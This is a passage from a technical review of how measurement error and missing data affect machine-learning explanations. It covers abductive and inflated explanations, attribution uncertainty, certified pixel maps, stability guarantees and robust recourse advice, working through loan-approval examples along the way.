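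Even when the prediction is the same throughout the uncertainty region, it can also be less secure at the true input than at the recorded one. The applicant's recorded figures exceed the lender's requirement by 20, but the least favourable figures consistent with the rounding exceed it by only 10. For models that report a confidence, a solver could find the lowest confidence in the uncertainty region, using the same kind of calculation that Chagas and colleagues applied to the region of an explanation.

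### Explanations that treat a recorded value as exact

At a radius of 20, "income is 70" is a valid distance-restricted explanation of the approval. But if the true income is 65 and the true debt is 40, both errors are within 20. Income then exceeds debt by only 25, so the lender would refuse.

The explanation's region is a line segment on which income is fixed at one value and debt ranges from 0 to 40. If the error in income is continuous, the probability that the true income equals that value is zero. Every abductive explanation that fixes a continuous feature at a single value has this limitation, unless the value is exact.

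An empty explanation avoids the problem. If income and debt can each be wrong by at most 5, the distance-restricted explanation at a radius of 5 fixes no features, so its guarantee covers every possible true input. Although empty, the explanation shows that measurement errors of this size could not have changed the decision.

### Replacing values with ranges

When an explanation has to mention features, it can give each one a range instead of a value. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, start from an ordinary abductive explanation with features S and replace each value xⱼ by a set Eⱼ that contains it, such that

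f(z) = f(x) for every input z with zⱼ in Eⱼ for all j in S

Features outside S can still take any value. Each set must be as large as possible, meaning that adding any other value to it would allow an exception.

One example is a rule-based model of accident risk. It classifies a young adult with a red car as a risk, and the ordinary explanation is "young adult and red car". The algorithm tries the other values one at a time and keeps each one that a solver shows cannot change the prediction. The resulting explanation is "young adult or senior, and a car that is red, blue, green or black". The prediction would therefore hold even if we knew only that the car was blue or black.

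For numerical features, the algorithm raises the upper limit in small steps until the solver finds an exception, goes back one step, and then lowers the lower limit in the same way. In another example, a student's score is either the project mark or the sum of 30% of the quiz mark, 60% of the exam mark and 10% of the homework mark, whichever is larger. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. The student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for the homework and 8 for the project.

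The ordinary explanation of the B is "quiz 5 and project 8", because even full marks for the exam and homework would then give a weighted sum of only 8.5. Inflating this explanation in steps of 0.2 gives a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8. A marking error of half a point in either could not change the grade.

For tree-based models, the algorithm can move from one cut-off to the next without missing anything, and a measurement error has no effect if no cut-off lies within the error range.

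Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests of 100 trees for 38 datasets. An inflated explanation took 7 seconds on average, with dataset averages from 0.02 to 144 seconds. The ranges grew on all but three datasets. But the researchers measured growth by the number of values or intervals added, which is hard to relate to measurement error. On the MAGIC telescope data, the ranges grew by an average of 832 intervals. A forest with thousands of cut-offs can divide a feature so finely that even 832 intervals together might be narrower than the instrument's error.

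### Ranges that miss the uncertainty region

Inflation doesn't guarantee containment, because the result depends on which feature's range grows first. The ordinary explanation for the lender's applicant is "income is 70 and debt is 20". If the income range grows first, income can take any value from 50 to 100, since 50 − 20 is exactly 30. Debt then can't rise, so the explanation becomes "income ≥ 50 and debt ≤ 20". If the debt range grows first, the explanation becomes "income ≥ 70 and debt ≤ 40".

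Neither explanation covers every possible version of the rounded applicant, whose income could be as low as 65 and debt as high as 25, even though the lender approves them all. Starting from the uncertainty region instead of the recorded point fixes this. The solver first checks that the prediction is constant for incomes from 65 to 75 and debts from 15 to 25, and the ranges then grow. Growing the debt range first gives "income ≥ 65 and debt ≤ 35", while growing the income range first gives "income ≥ 55 and debt ≤ 25", and both cover every possible true input.

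Choosing the largest region removes the dependence on order. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) measures a region's size by multiplying the shares of each feature's range that it includes. One solver proposes the largest region that contains the instance and that no known exception rules out, and another searches that region for an exception. They repeat this until the second solver finds no exception, at which point the last region proposed is the largest valid one.

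On half of the 12 datasets tested, the largest regions had at least twice the average coverage of ordinary inflated explanations. The tests used random forests and 25 instances per dataset. On bupa, a liver disease dataset, average coverage rose from 0.4% to 4.2% of the input space. The search took 33 seconds on average with the fastest solver and more than three minutes on the slowest dataset, while ordinary inflation took less than a second. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features and cut-offs.

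The largest region can still miss part of the uncertainty region. In the lender example, the largest region is "income ≥ 65 and debt ≤ 35", which happens to cover the rounded figures. But if income could be wrong by 8 and debt by 3, the true income might be 62, which is outside the region, even though the lender would approve the applicant at every income and debt within those errors. The first solver already considers only ranges that contain the recorded value. To prevent this problem, an analyst could require the ranges to contain the whole error range instead.

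### Faster inflation

Small steps make inflation slow. Raising a limit by 20 in steps of 0.2 takes about 100 solver calls, while a binary search takes about seven. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, replace the search with a single optimisation problem. Their method, Onestep, finds the smallest value above the recorded one at which the prediction can change, and sets the upper limit just below it. It finds the lower limit in the same way.

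Onestep can still expand the first feature's range so far that later ranges have too little room. A second method, Twostep, first expands each range by only a fraction p of the available distance, then expands all the ranges again as far as possible. With p at one half and income expanded first, the lender's income range initially stops at 60 instead of 50. The final explanation, "income ≥ 55 and debt ≤ 25", covers the rounded applicant, unlike Onestep's "income ≥ 50 and debt ≤ 20".

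The researchers tested both methods on 12 datasets, using linear classifiers and small neural networks. The table gives results for the networks on five of the datasets, with p at 0.25. "Cases covered" is the average number of cases in the dataset that fall within an explanation's ranges.

| Dataset (features, cases) | Cases covered, Onestep | Cases covered, Twostep | Seconds, Onestep | Seconds, Twostep |
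|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes (4, 1,372) | 25.2 | 33.3 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Pima diabetes (8, 768) | 7.4 | 8.9 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Glass (9, 214) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Breast cancer (30, 569) | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.70 | 3.02 |
| Ionosphere, radar data (34, 351) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.94 | 4.02 |

Twostep covered 73% more cases than Onestep on the glass data, but made almost no difference on the datasets with the most features. On those datasets, the average explanation covered practically nothing except the instance itself. Rocha Filho and colleagues describe Onestep as more efficient than the 2023 method, but they compared only their own two methods, so the size of that improvement is unknown.

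Another of their tests comes close to checking containment. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, made 100 copies of each instance by changing every feature by up to 0.1, and counted how many copies each explanation covered. For the breast cancer and ionosphere data, they reduced the limit to 0.001, which is smaller than many realistic measurement errors, because with many features both methods might otherwise cover none of the copies.

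A copy has to fall within every range at once, which is unlikely when there are many features. If each range includes 90% of the possible true values of its feature and the errors are independent, an explanation with 30 features covers the true input only about 4% of the time. Starting from the uncertainty region avoids this problem, provided the prediction is constant there.

### Missing values and sets of predictions

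A missing value is an extreme case of measurement error, in which the true value could be anywhere in the feature's range. The prediction often varies over such a large region. Béjar and colleagues therefore generalise the prediction from one class to a set:

F(U) = { f(z) : z in U }

The possible predictions are the classes that the model assigns to at least one possible input. To find them, a solver checks for each class whether some way of filling in the unknown values leads to it. Four classes therefore need four checks, even if there are infinitely many possible inputs.

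An explanation is then a minimal set of reported features that keeps the prediction within F(U), whatever values the other features take. For the dengue patient with no temperature reading or neutrophil count, the possible predictions were "likely" and "very likely". Of the four remaining measurements, the platelet count and either the white cell count or the haematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) are enough to exclude the other classes.

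The usual one-pass deletion finds such explanations if it starts from only the reported features. Béjar and colleagues proved that missing values don't make the task harder. Subercaseaux and colleagues represent even an ordinary abductive explanation as a partly blank input whose possible completions all receive the same prediction. A missing feature is then one whose value the explanation cannot fix.

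The explanation also remains valid once the missing values are known. Whatever the patient's temperature turns out to be, the platelet and white cell counts still guarantee "likely" or "very likely", and neither count can be dropped. A doctor who wants to know why the tree predicted one rather than the other needs a new explanation, which may have to include the temperature.

The common alternative is to fill in each missing value with a typical one and explain the resulting prediction. Suppose the lender knows that an applicant's income is 70 but doesn't know their debt. Filling in the average debt of 25 gives an approval. But the true debt could be as high as 50, and the lender would refuse anyone with this income and a debt above 40, so the single prediction doesn't show that the applicant might be refused.

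The set of possible predictions shows when the prediction is uncertain, but with only two classes, the set for an uncertain case contains both, which leaves nothing to explain. Sets are more useful when there are several classes or when the reported values determine the prediction. An applicant with an income of 85 is approved whatever the debt, so "income is 85" explains the approval. For undecided cases, Béjar and colleagues suggest requiring only that the prediction stay within a chosen set with probability at least δ. If debts are uniformly distributed, the applicant with an income of 70 has an 80% chance of approval. They conjecture that existing algorithms for probabilistic explanations can handle missing values in this way, but they did not test this.

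The user can also choose the set of classes directly, for example to find out why an animal is not a mammal without asking what it is. In one example from each of five datasets, explanations of this kind needed one or two of the four to seven features on the relevant path through a decision tree. The experiment didn't compare these with explanations of the exact class, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from accepting several classes.

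Deliberately leaving values blank can expose a faulty model. Béjar and colleagues examined a published decision tree that diagnoses meningococcal meningitis. One path to the diagnosis describes a male patient over five years old whose only symptom is vomiting. When they removed the information about vomiting, the diagnosis did not change, because it was enough that the patient was male, over five, without a headache and living in a particular zone. The tree would therefore diagnose meningitis in such a patient even if he had no symptoms, which is hard to notice by reading the tree.

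The same definition works for measurement errors if we replace each reported value with a range. With the rounded figures, F(U) contains only "approve", and the explanation is "income between 65 and 75 and debt between 15 and 25", because neither range is enough alone. Inflation then widens the ranges to "income ≥ 65 and debt ≤ 35".

### Where the region comes from

Rounding and questionnaires that ask for an income band both give an uncertainty region with firm limits. Conflicting records give a list of possible values. If one credit agency reports a debt of 20 and another reports 35, and one of them is right, there are only two values to check.

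Measurement error usually has no firm limit. A laboratory might report 95% intervals for blood counts, and about one in twenty of these intervals will not contain the true value. If the uncertainty region contains the true input with probability 1 − α, a worst-case guarantee over the region holds for the true input with probability at least 1 − α.

The probability that the region contains the true input falls quickly when several features have errors. If ten features each have a 95% interval and the errors are independent, the probability that all ten intervals contain the true values is only 60%. To guarantee 95% overall, whatever the dependence between the errors, each interval needs a confidence of 99.5%. For normally distributed errors, this increases the half-width from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations. A wider region is more likely to contain inputs with a different prediction, so it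 may no longer be possible to guarantee that the model gives the same prediction throughout the region.

Data errors can affect the model as well as the applicant's figures. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) represents an uncertain dataset as a set of "possible worlds", versions of the data that could be correct given the dataset's missing entries, errors and inconsistencies. Each version of the training data can produce a different model, so a person whose own data are exact may still have a range of possible predictions.

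Suppose the lender learned its required difference of 30 from uncertain records, and the correct figure could be anything from 25 to 35. The rounded applicant would still be approved, because the difference is at least 40. But "income ≥ 65 and debt ≤ 35" would no longer guarantee approval, and the debt limit would have to fall to 30.

### Errors that occur together

So far the uncertainty region has been a box, in which each error can take any value regardless of the others. Real errors often have a common cause. Suppose income and debt can each be wrong by up to 20, and compare three ways in which the errors might be related:

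| Relation between the errors | Possible cause | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | The form counts a family loan both as income and as debt | 0% |
| Independent | Separate mistakes in two documents | 12.5% |
| Always opposite | The applicant overstates income and understates debt by the same amount, or the reverse | 25% |

In all three cases the individual errors are uniform with the same limits, but the decision is certain in the first and quite doubtful in the third. A box contains all three sets of possible inputs, so checking the whole box is safe but can be too cautious.

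Zhu and colleagues use zonotopes, shapes that can represent relations between values. Each value is a central estimate plus multiples of error terms that run from −1 to 1, and different values can share a term. If income is 70 + 20e and debt is 20 + 20e, their difference is always 50. If they had separate terms, the difference could be anything from 10 to 90.

Even when the uncertainty region has the correct shape, a rule with a separate range for each feature can be inadequate. When the errors in income and debt are equal, the lender approves every possible version of the applicant. But any rule with separate ranges that covers all these versions must allow incomes from 50 to 90 and debts from 0 to 40, so it also covers an income of 50 with a debt of 40, which the lender refuses. A condition on the difference between income and debt would work.

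Alternatively, the solver can consider only inputs that satisfy a constraint on the errors, as the definition used by Béjar and colleagues allows. The rule "income from 50 to 90 and debt from 0 to 40" is then valid for this applicant. It would mislead another applicant who read it without the constraint. It could also suggest that the model depends on the ranges it names, when the constraint alone makes the rule valid. Cooper and Amgoud identified a similar danger for constraints on impossible inputs.

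### Regions that are too small or too large

If the region is too small, the guarantee can fail without warning. Suppose the analyst assumes rounding errors of up to 5 and reports "income ≥ 65 and debt ≤ 35", but the income was an estimate that could be wrong by up to 20. If the errors are uniform, the rule applies to the true figures only 62.5% of the time, although the lender would still approve the applicant about 97% of the time.

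A region that is too large causes a more visible failure. If the analyst allows errors of 20 in both figures when the errors are at most 5, the set of predictions contains both "approve" and "refuse", and the method can't explain the decision, even though errors of at most 5 could not change it. The applicant may then have to supply documents that don't affect the outcome.

Boxes tend to be too large when there are many features, because they include the case where every error is at its worst at once. Suppose a score adds up 100 features, each with an independent, uniform error of up to 1 in either direction. The total could be wrong by 100, but 95% of the time it is wrong by no more than about 11. Because a worst-case guarantee has to allow for an error of 100, a probabilistic guarantee is more sensible for accidental errors like these.

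Approximations can also enlarge a region. Zhu and colleagues found that simplifying the zonotope after each training step added a small excess, which could compound from step to step and make the zonotope grow without limit, even though a finite shape containing all the possible models existed. They designed a simplification method that prevents this growth for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

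When the size of the errors is itself uncertain, the analyst can report the largest factor by which the region can be enlarged or shrunk that keeps the prediction the same throughout it. For the rounded applicant, the factor is 2, because the approval holds for errors of up to 10 in both figures. For an income error of 20 and a debt error of 5, the factor is 0.8, so the approval is certain only if the real errors are at most 16 and 4. A binary search finds the factor to within a thousandth of its starting range in about ten solver calls. The applicant can compare the factor with whatever is later learned about the errors.

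## Importance scores for noisy inputs

A prediction can stay the same for every possible true input while its explanation changes. Attributions, which score each feature's importance to the prediction, are especially prone to this. For example, if a model multiplies two measurements, f = x₁x₂, and each feature is scored by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that feature, then the first feature's score is x₂ and the second's is x₁. The output is 4.2 at both (2.0, 2.1) and (2.1, 2.0), but the scores change from 2.1 and 2.0 to 2.0 and 2.1, so the second feature replaces the first as the more important one.

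Both rankings are correct, because the model is slightly more sensitive to a different feature at each point. But if each measurement can be wrong by 0.1, nobody can tell which ranking applies to the true input.

In this example the scores barely change, and a reader would conclude from them that the two features matter about equally. In other models the scores change more abruptly. If the output is the larger of the two measurements, f = max(x₁, x₂), it is 2.1 at both points, but the scores switch from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0. A ReLU neural network is also piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps between them. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work that changes too small to see can rearrange an image classifier's importance scores while the prediction stays the same.

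Instability also depends on the kind of score. A common alternative multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. For f = x₁x₂, this gives both features a score of 4.2 at both points, so they always tie. Scores can also stay the same when the decision changes. The lender's decision depends on income minus debt, and the gradient of that difference is 1 for income and −1 for debt for every applicant, whether or not they receive the same decision.

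### Passing the noise through to the scores

One response is to estimate how much the input errors could change the scores, and to report them with error bars. The direct way is to sample many possible true inputs from the error distribution, explain each one and measure the spread of the scores. For f = x₁x₂ at (2.0, 2.1), with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.1, the ranking of the two features reverses in about 24% of the samples.

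The linear approximation JΣJᵀ, mentioned at the start, avoids the sampling. Σ holds the variances and covariances of the input errors, and J the rate at which each score (row) changes with each feature (column). For f = x₁x₂, each score equals the other feature, so

J = [0 1; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. If both errors have a variance of 0.01, both scores do too.

The covariance of the two scores matters as much as their variances. If the covariance is c, the gap between the scores has a variance of 0.02 − 2c. When the two errors are always equal, c is 0.01 and the variance of the gap is zero. The gap is then 0.1 for every possible true input, so the ranking is certain even though the error bars around the two scores overlap. A chart with a separate error bar for each feature doesn't show the covariance.

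The linear approximation fails for f = max(x₁, x₂). At (2.0, 2.1), tiny changes in the input don't change the scores, so J is zero and the formula predicts no uncertainty at any noise level. But when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the scores switch in 24% of samples. At (2.0, 2.0), where the features tie, even the slightest noise switches them half the time.

Chiaburu and colleagues found similar patterns in real networks. They compared the formula with sampling for five attribution methods, using one network that classifies handwritten digits and another that predicts the fuel economy of cars. The noise had standard deviations from 0.000001 to 0.5.

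For occlusion, which covers parts of the input and measures how the output changes, the two estimates agreed on both datasets. On the car data, they also agreed for gradient times input and for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path to the input. For plain gradients on the car data, the formula gave zero, as did sampling while the noise was small. On the digits, all four gradient-based methods behaved as if the input were on a tie, and the scores varied just as much however small the noise became. Chiaburu and colleagues attribute this to the ReLUs, and the effect disappeared when they removed the ReLUs. Digit images may contain many ties because their blank backgrounds are exactly uniform, but Chiaburu and colleagues did not test this.

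The formula is therefore safest when an analyst has compared it with sampling for the model and method in use. It does not always take less computation than sampling, because estimating J takes one extra explanation for each input value, which means nine for a car but 2,352 for a digit image stored in colour. After that, an analyst can calculate the uncertainty for any noise level without new explanations. The experiments averaged over only ten inputs per dataset and assumed that every feature had an independent error of the same size. Real instruments have errors of different sizes that may be related, so an analyst would need a Σ that describes them.

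### What the intervals in interval-valued SHAP represent

An interval around a score may reflect uncertainty about the training data rather than measurement error. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculate such intervals for SHAP scores in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*.

A decision tree sends each input to a leaf and outputs the share of that leaf's training cases that belong to the class of interest. If 10 of a leaf's 30 cases are diabetic, it outputs 0.333. Zhu and colleagues ask how the output could change if the leaf contained a few more cases with unknown labels. With n cases of the class out of N, and m unlabelled ones added, the output lies between

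n / (N + m) and (n + m) / (N + m)

One extra case in this leaf gives a range from 0.323 to 0.355. The user chooses s, the total number of extra cases for the whole tree.

For a fixed tree and patient, each SHAP score is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs, so ranges for the leaf outputs give a range for the score. The pessimistic version of the method places the extra cases where they widen that range most. It can place them one at a time because each additional case in a leaf has less effect than the one before. The averaging version places them at random and averages the resulting limits.

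Their example is a tree that predicts diabetes. The tree classifies one patient as not diabetic, and that patient's three largest scores with s = 2, listed below, all count towards that prediction.

| Feature | Size of score | Pessimistic interval | Averaged interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 | 0.135 to 0.138 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 | 0.128 to 0.131 |
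| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 | 0.057 to 0.060 |

In the pessimistic version, the score ranges for glucose and body mass index overlap, so Zhu and colleagues treat their order as uncertain, but both are clearly above the range for age. The overlap may exaggerate the uncertainty, since the lowest glucose score and the highest body mass index score can require different leaf outputs. Zhu and colleagues note that the same method can calculate a range for the difference between two scores, which would settle the order directly, but they use the simpler comparison in their experiments.

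The patient's measurements and the tree's cut-offs stay fixed, so the glucose interval does not account for error in the glucose reading. A different reading could put the patient in another leaf and change the weights in the sum.

For trees, the effect of input error is fairly easy to work out separately. Like the prediction, the scores can't change if no cut-off lies within the error range of any feature. If a cut-off does lie within one of those ranges, the scores may jump by far more than one would expect from the interval. The true measurement could then be on either side of that cut-off, so an analyst could find the full range of scores by calculating them once for each possible combination of sides.

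### Certifying individual pixels

Another response is to prove that part of an attribution would stay the same if someone recomputed it for a slightly different input. By contrast, the regions of fidelity discussed earlier are those in which an already fitted surrogate continues to match the model.

Anani and colleagues provide such a certificate for each pixel of an image. Earlier certificates gave only one number for the similarity between two whole maps of scores. Their method works with any attribution method and has four steps:

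1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and repeat this to make many noisy copies of the image.
2. Run the attribution method on each copy.
3. In each resulting map, mark the K% of pixels with the highest scores as important and the rest as unimportant.
4. For each pixel, count the votes across the copies. If the evidence shows that one label has a probability above a threshold τ, certify the pixel with that label. Otherwise, leave it undecided.

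The certified label then stays the same for every image within a distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹(τ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability τ. The distance is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. With their usual settings, a σ of 0.15 and a τ of 0.75, R is 0.10.

One example is the model f = x₁x₂, where only the higher-scoring of the two features counts as important. With σ = 0.1, the first feature scores higher in 76% of noisy copies of the point (2.0, 2.1). This is just above the threshold, so with enough samples the method certifies the first feature as important within a radius of 0.067. The ranking reverses at a distance of 0.071. The point (2.1, 2.0) is 0.14 away, so the certificate correctly excludes it.

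The certificate applies to the smoothed explanation that results from the vote, not to the map that the attribution method produces for the original image. A pixel that is unimportant in the original map but important in 90% of the noisy copies is still certified as important. The original map can still change completely after a tiny change to the image, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to show users the certified map instead.

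The radius is also very small compared with ordinary noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.10 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image alters each value by about 0.00026, less than a tenth of the smallest step in a standard 8-bit image. Random noise with a standard deviation of one such step would move the image by about 15 times the radius. The certificate is therefore more useful against a tiny deliberate change than against camera noise. The votes are more informative about noise, because they estimate how often a pixel stays important under noise similar to the Gaussian noise in the test.

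Raising τ to 0.95 would increase the radius to 0.25, but in the experiments the share of certified pixels then fell to zero because 100 noisy copies were too few. Even if a pixel gets the same label in all 100, the label's probability can only be shown to be above 0.933 at the 99.9% confidence that Anani and colleagues required.

### Stable maps and useful maps

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers, using 100 images that two of the classifiers had identified with high confidence. RISE and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) did best overall. RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the effects on the output, while LRP passes the output score backwards through the network. When the methods scored the input pixels directly, these two had the most certified pixels. The other methods that work backwards through the network, including plain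 gradients, had almost none.

One experiment tested whether the certified pixels were in the right place by joining four images of different classes into a grid and explaining one of the classes. The score was the share of pixels certified as important that fell in the matching image, so pixels chosen at random would score 25%. With K at 10%, RISE, LRP and occlusion scored close to 100%.

Plain gradients produced the opposite result when Anani and colleagues calculated them at the network's final layer. Nearly all the pixels received certificates, but the important ones were in the right image no more often than chance. The maps were almost constant grids that barely depended on the input. Because a map can be stable without explaining anything, a high certification rate needs to be paired with a second test.

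The rate can also be misleadingly high because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. With K at 5%, a method could certify most of an image as unimportant without establishing which pixels matter. Certification also takes a lot of computation. RISE uses 6,000 random masks for each map, so explaining 100 noisy copies of one image takes 600,000 classifier runs.

### Adding features to an explanation

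A third response keeps the scores unchanged and tests the features they select. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, start with the top quarter of features and hide the rest from the model. They then reveal a few of the hidden features and check whether the prediction changes. If the selected features account for the prediction, revealing a few more from the same input should not change it.

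In one example, a classifier recognises a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches of a photograph that LIME selects. When three more patches become visible, the prediction changes to "coral reef".

Let S be the selected set, and f(S) the prediction when the model sees only the features in S. The explanation is hard stable with radius r if

f(T) = f(S) for every set T that contains S and at most r other features

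Soft stability allows exceptions. It is measured by the stability rate, the probability that f(T) = f(S) when T is drawn uniformly at random from those sets. A rate of 1 is equivalent to hard stability. Hard stability gives a worst-case guarantee, as abductive explanations do, while soft stability gives a probabilistic one, as anchors do.

To estimate the rate, Jin and colleagues draw N sets and count how many keep the prediction. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

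N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

They set both ε and δ to 0.1, which gives 150 samples, but an error of 10 percentage points is quite large.

They also use sampling to certify what they call hard stability, with the same calculation as for a run of matching samples in Anchors. If all 150 sampled sets keep the prediction, then with 90% confidence at most about 1.5% of the possible sets can change it. This is useful, but it doesn't establish hard stability, which they define as allowing no exceptions. For a small radius, checking every set is feasible. Their images have 196 patches, 49 of them in the explanation, so adding up to two of the others gives 10,879 sets, and adding up to three gives about 530,000.

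Nearly 98% of the sets for a radius of three add exactly three patches, because there are far more ways to add three than one or two. A change that occurs only when a single patch is added would therefore hardly affect the rate. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that calculates a separate rate for each number of added features and takes the lowest, which would reveal such a change.

### How much the sampled guarantees improve on smoothing

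The earlier method, MuS, gives a real worst-case guarantee, but only for a smoothed classifier. It averages the model's predictions over many copies of the input in which each feature stays visible with probability λ. If p₁ and p₂ are the averaged probabilities of the two leading classes, the prediction is stable for up to

(p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

added features. The probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ). With λ at 0.25, this is two features out of 196. A smaller λ increases the limit but hides more of the input, which makes the classifier less accurate. As with the pixel certificates, the guarantee doesn't carry over to the original model.

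Sampling works on the original classifier and gave informative stability rates far beyond the radii MuS can reach. On the image classifiers, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from gradient-based methods, and all of them were more stable than random selections. On RoBERTa, a language model, the differences were less clear, and MuS was competitive at small radii with very heavy smoothing. The gain over MuS comes partly from a weaker requirement, since the new method tolerates exceptions and MuS does not.

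Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with λ at 0.5 or more, often made explanations more stable with little loss of accuracy. The improvement was largest for two older image networks. They also proved that smoothing raises a lower bound on the stability rate, multiplying the bound's distance from 1 by λ. If the bound is 0.8 without smoothing, it becomes 0.9 with λ at 0.5. Only the bound is guaranteed to rise, so the true rate may improve by less.

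This stability covers only changes in which features are visible. Revealed features always have their recorded values, so errors in the input aren't covered. Suppose the lender's analyst selects income as the explanation and hides debt by setting it to zero. The model approves an income of 70 with no debt, and still approves when the recorded debt of 20 is revealed, so the explanation is hard stable at the largest possible radius. But if the true debt is 45, the lender would refuse.

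The definition also compares each prediction with f(S), not with the prediction for the full input. An explanation could therefore be stable at a small radius even though the selected features lead the model to the wrong class. Someone using the stability rate should first check that the selected features reproduce the original prediction.

### Showing uncertainty or suppressing it

Error bars help only if people can use them. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) tested two ways of handling uncertain inputs in explanations of a model that rates red wine from five chemical measurements. Two of the measurements, alcohol and vinegar taint, were uncertain.

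The "show" version used sampling to calculate how much each feature's contribution could vary, and displayed the result as a ± figure. The "suppress" version changed the explanation so that it relied less on the uncertain measurements. It fitted LIME's linear surrogate with an extra penalty of

λ Σ σⱼ² wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j, σⱼ is the standard deviation of its error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights on uncertain features shrink, and other features take over some of their role. For one wine, the contribution of alcohol fell from +2.5 to +1.3, while that of sulphur dioxide rose from 0.9 to 1.4. Users could also view the explanation without suppression.

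The model did not change, so it still relied on alcohol as much as before. The suppressed explanation describes the model less accurately, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it could mislead people about which features matter. They report that suppression can improve "expected faithfulness" in simulations, but this measure compares the explanation's output for noisy inputs with the model's output for the original input. A surrogate that always returned the model's output for the original input would get a perfect score, so an explanation can score well by being insensitive to noise even where the model is sensitive. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the model to depend less on uncertain features, which removes the mismatch between explanation and model, but they did not use it in the user study.

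They first interviewed 12 people, mostly students. Several said that the ± figures helped them understand where the uncertainty in the final rating came from. Others used the figures less carefully. One participant thought vinegar taint should have raised a wine's score, and used the ± 1.0 beside the taint's contribution as a reason to add a point.

The main study had 131 online participants. They saw the model's predicted quality score for each wine and had to accept wines with a quality score above 50 and reject the others. All the wines were borderline. Each person judged 15 wines with one of five displays and 15 with another. The displays were no explanation, an ordinary explanation, "show", "suppress", and a combination of "show" and "suppress".

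Showing the uncertainty made people slower, at 18.3 seconds per wine compared with 15.3 for the ordinary explanation, but didn't significantly change their accuracy, trust or confidence. With suppression, people made 13.9 correct decisions out of 15, compared with 12.6 for the ordinary explanation and 12.0 for showing the uncertainty. Their agreement that they trusted the system rose from 1.35 to 1.92, where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree". The combined display increased trust by nearly as much and took no longer to use than the ordinary explanation.

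These results are weaker evidence for suppression than they seem, because the model's score was on the correct side of 50 for every wine in the study. Anything that persuaded people to follow the model would have made them more accurate, whether or not they understood the uncertainty better. Wang and colleagues expected suppression to also increase trust in wrong predictions, and left that question for later research.

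Among participants who saw the ± figures, those who were comfortable with uncertainty gave scores an average of 2.1 points from the model's, while the others' scores differed by an average of 3.6 points. The larger difference might have been an advantage if the model had sometimes been wrong.

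## Advice on changing a decision when a person's data are uncertain

After a refusal, a loan applicant may care less about the reason than about what to do next. Recourse is advice on what a person could change to obtain a different decision. Most methods look for the smallest change that would lead the model to approve, and researchers often call the changed input a counterfactual explanation. For example, if the lender requires income to exceed debt by 30, an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 30 would need to raise their income by 10.

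This advice leaves no margin for error. If the true debt is 31, the applicant can raise their income by 10, apply again and still be refused. If each figure may be off by up to 5, and errors in either direction are equally likely, the advice fails about half the time.

### Why the cheapest advice is fragile

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, proved that the advice requiring the least effort generally fails for some plausible version of the person, however small the possible error in their data. Suppose this advice worked for everyone within a small distance of the recorded person. It would then work for somebody who starts slightly further from approval. The recorded person could do slightly less, end up where that other person ends up, and still get approval, so the original advice didn't require the least effort.

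The argument depends on smaller changes taking less effort and always being possible. If a feature, such as years of schooling, changes only in whole steps, the last step may go past the boundary and leave some margin by accident.

A lender could instead promise to approve anyone who follows its advice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that keeping this promise can hurt both the lender and the borrower, because a borrower who still can't afford the loan may go bankrupt. They want the advice itself to allow for uncertainty in the borrower's data.

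### Advice that works for every plausible applicant

Let U be the uncertainty region, f the model and a the change that the advice recommends. Robust recourse is the solution to

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x′ + a) = "approve" for every x′ in U

As with explanations, the guarantee has to cover the whole uncertainty region, but here the action first moves the region.

For a linear model, the solution is simple. Suppose the model approves when w·x ≥ b, where w contains the weights, and the true input is x + Δ, with an error Δ of size at most ε. After the change, approval requires

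w·x + w·a + w·Δ ≥ b for every such Δ

Only the last term on the left depends on the error. Its lowest possible value is −ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖*, the dual norm of the weights, is the most that an error of size 1 can change the score. The condition becomes

w·(x + a) ≥ b + ε‖w‖*

For a linear model, robust advice is therefore ordinary advice for the same model with its threshold raised by ε‖w‖*. Any method that finds ordinary advice for such models can also find robust advice.

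The lender's weights are 1 for income and −1 for debt. If each figure can be off by 5, the worst case is a true income of 45 and a true debt of 35. The dual norm is then the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2, so the required difference rises by 10. The applicant has to raise income by 20 instead of 10. Other limits on the errors give other answers:

| Limit on the errors | Dual norm | Required difference | Rise in income |
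|---|---|---|---|
| Each at most 5 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
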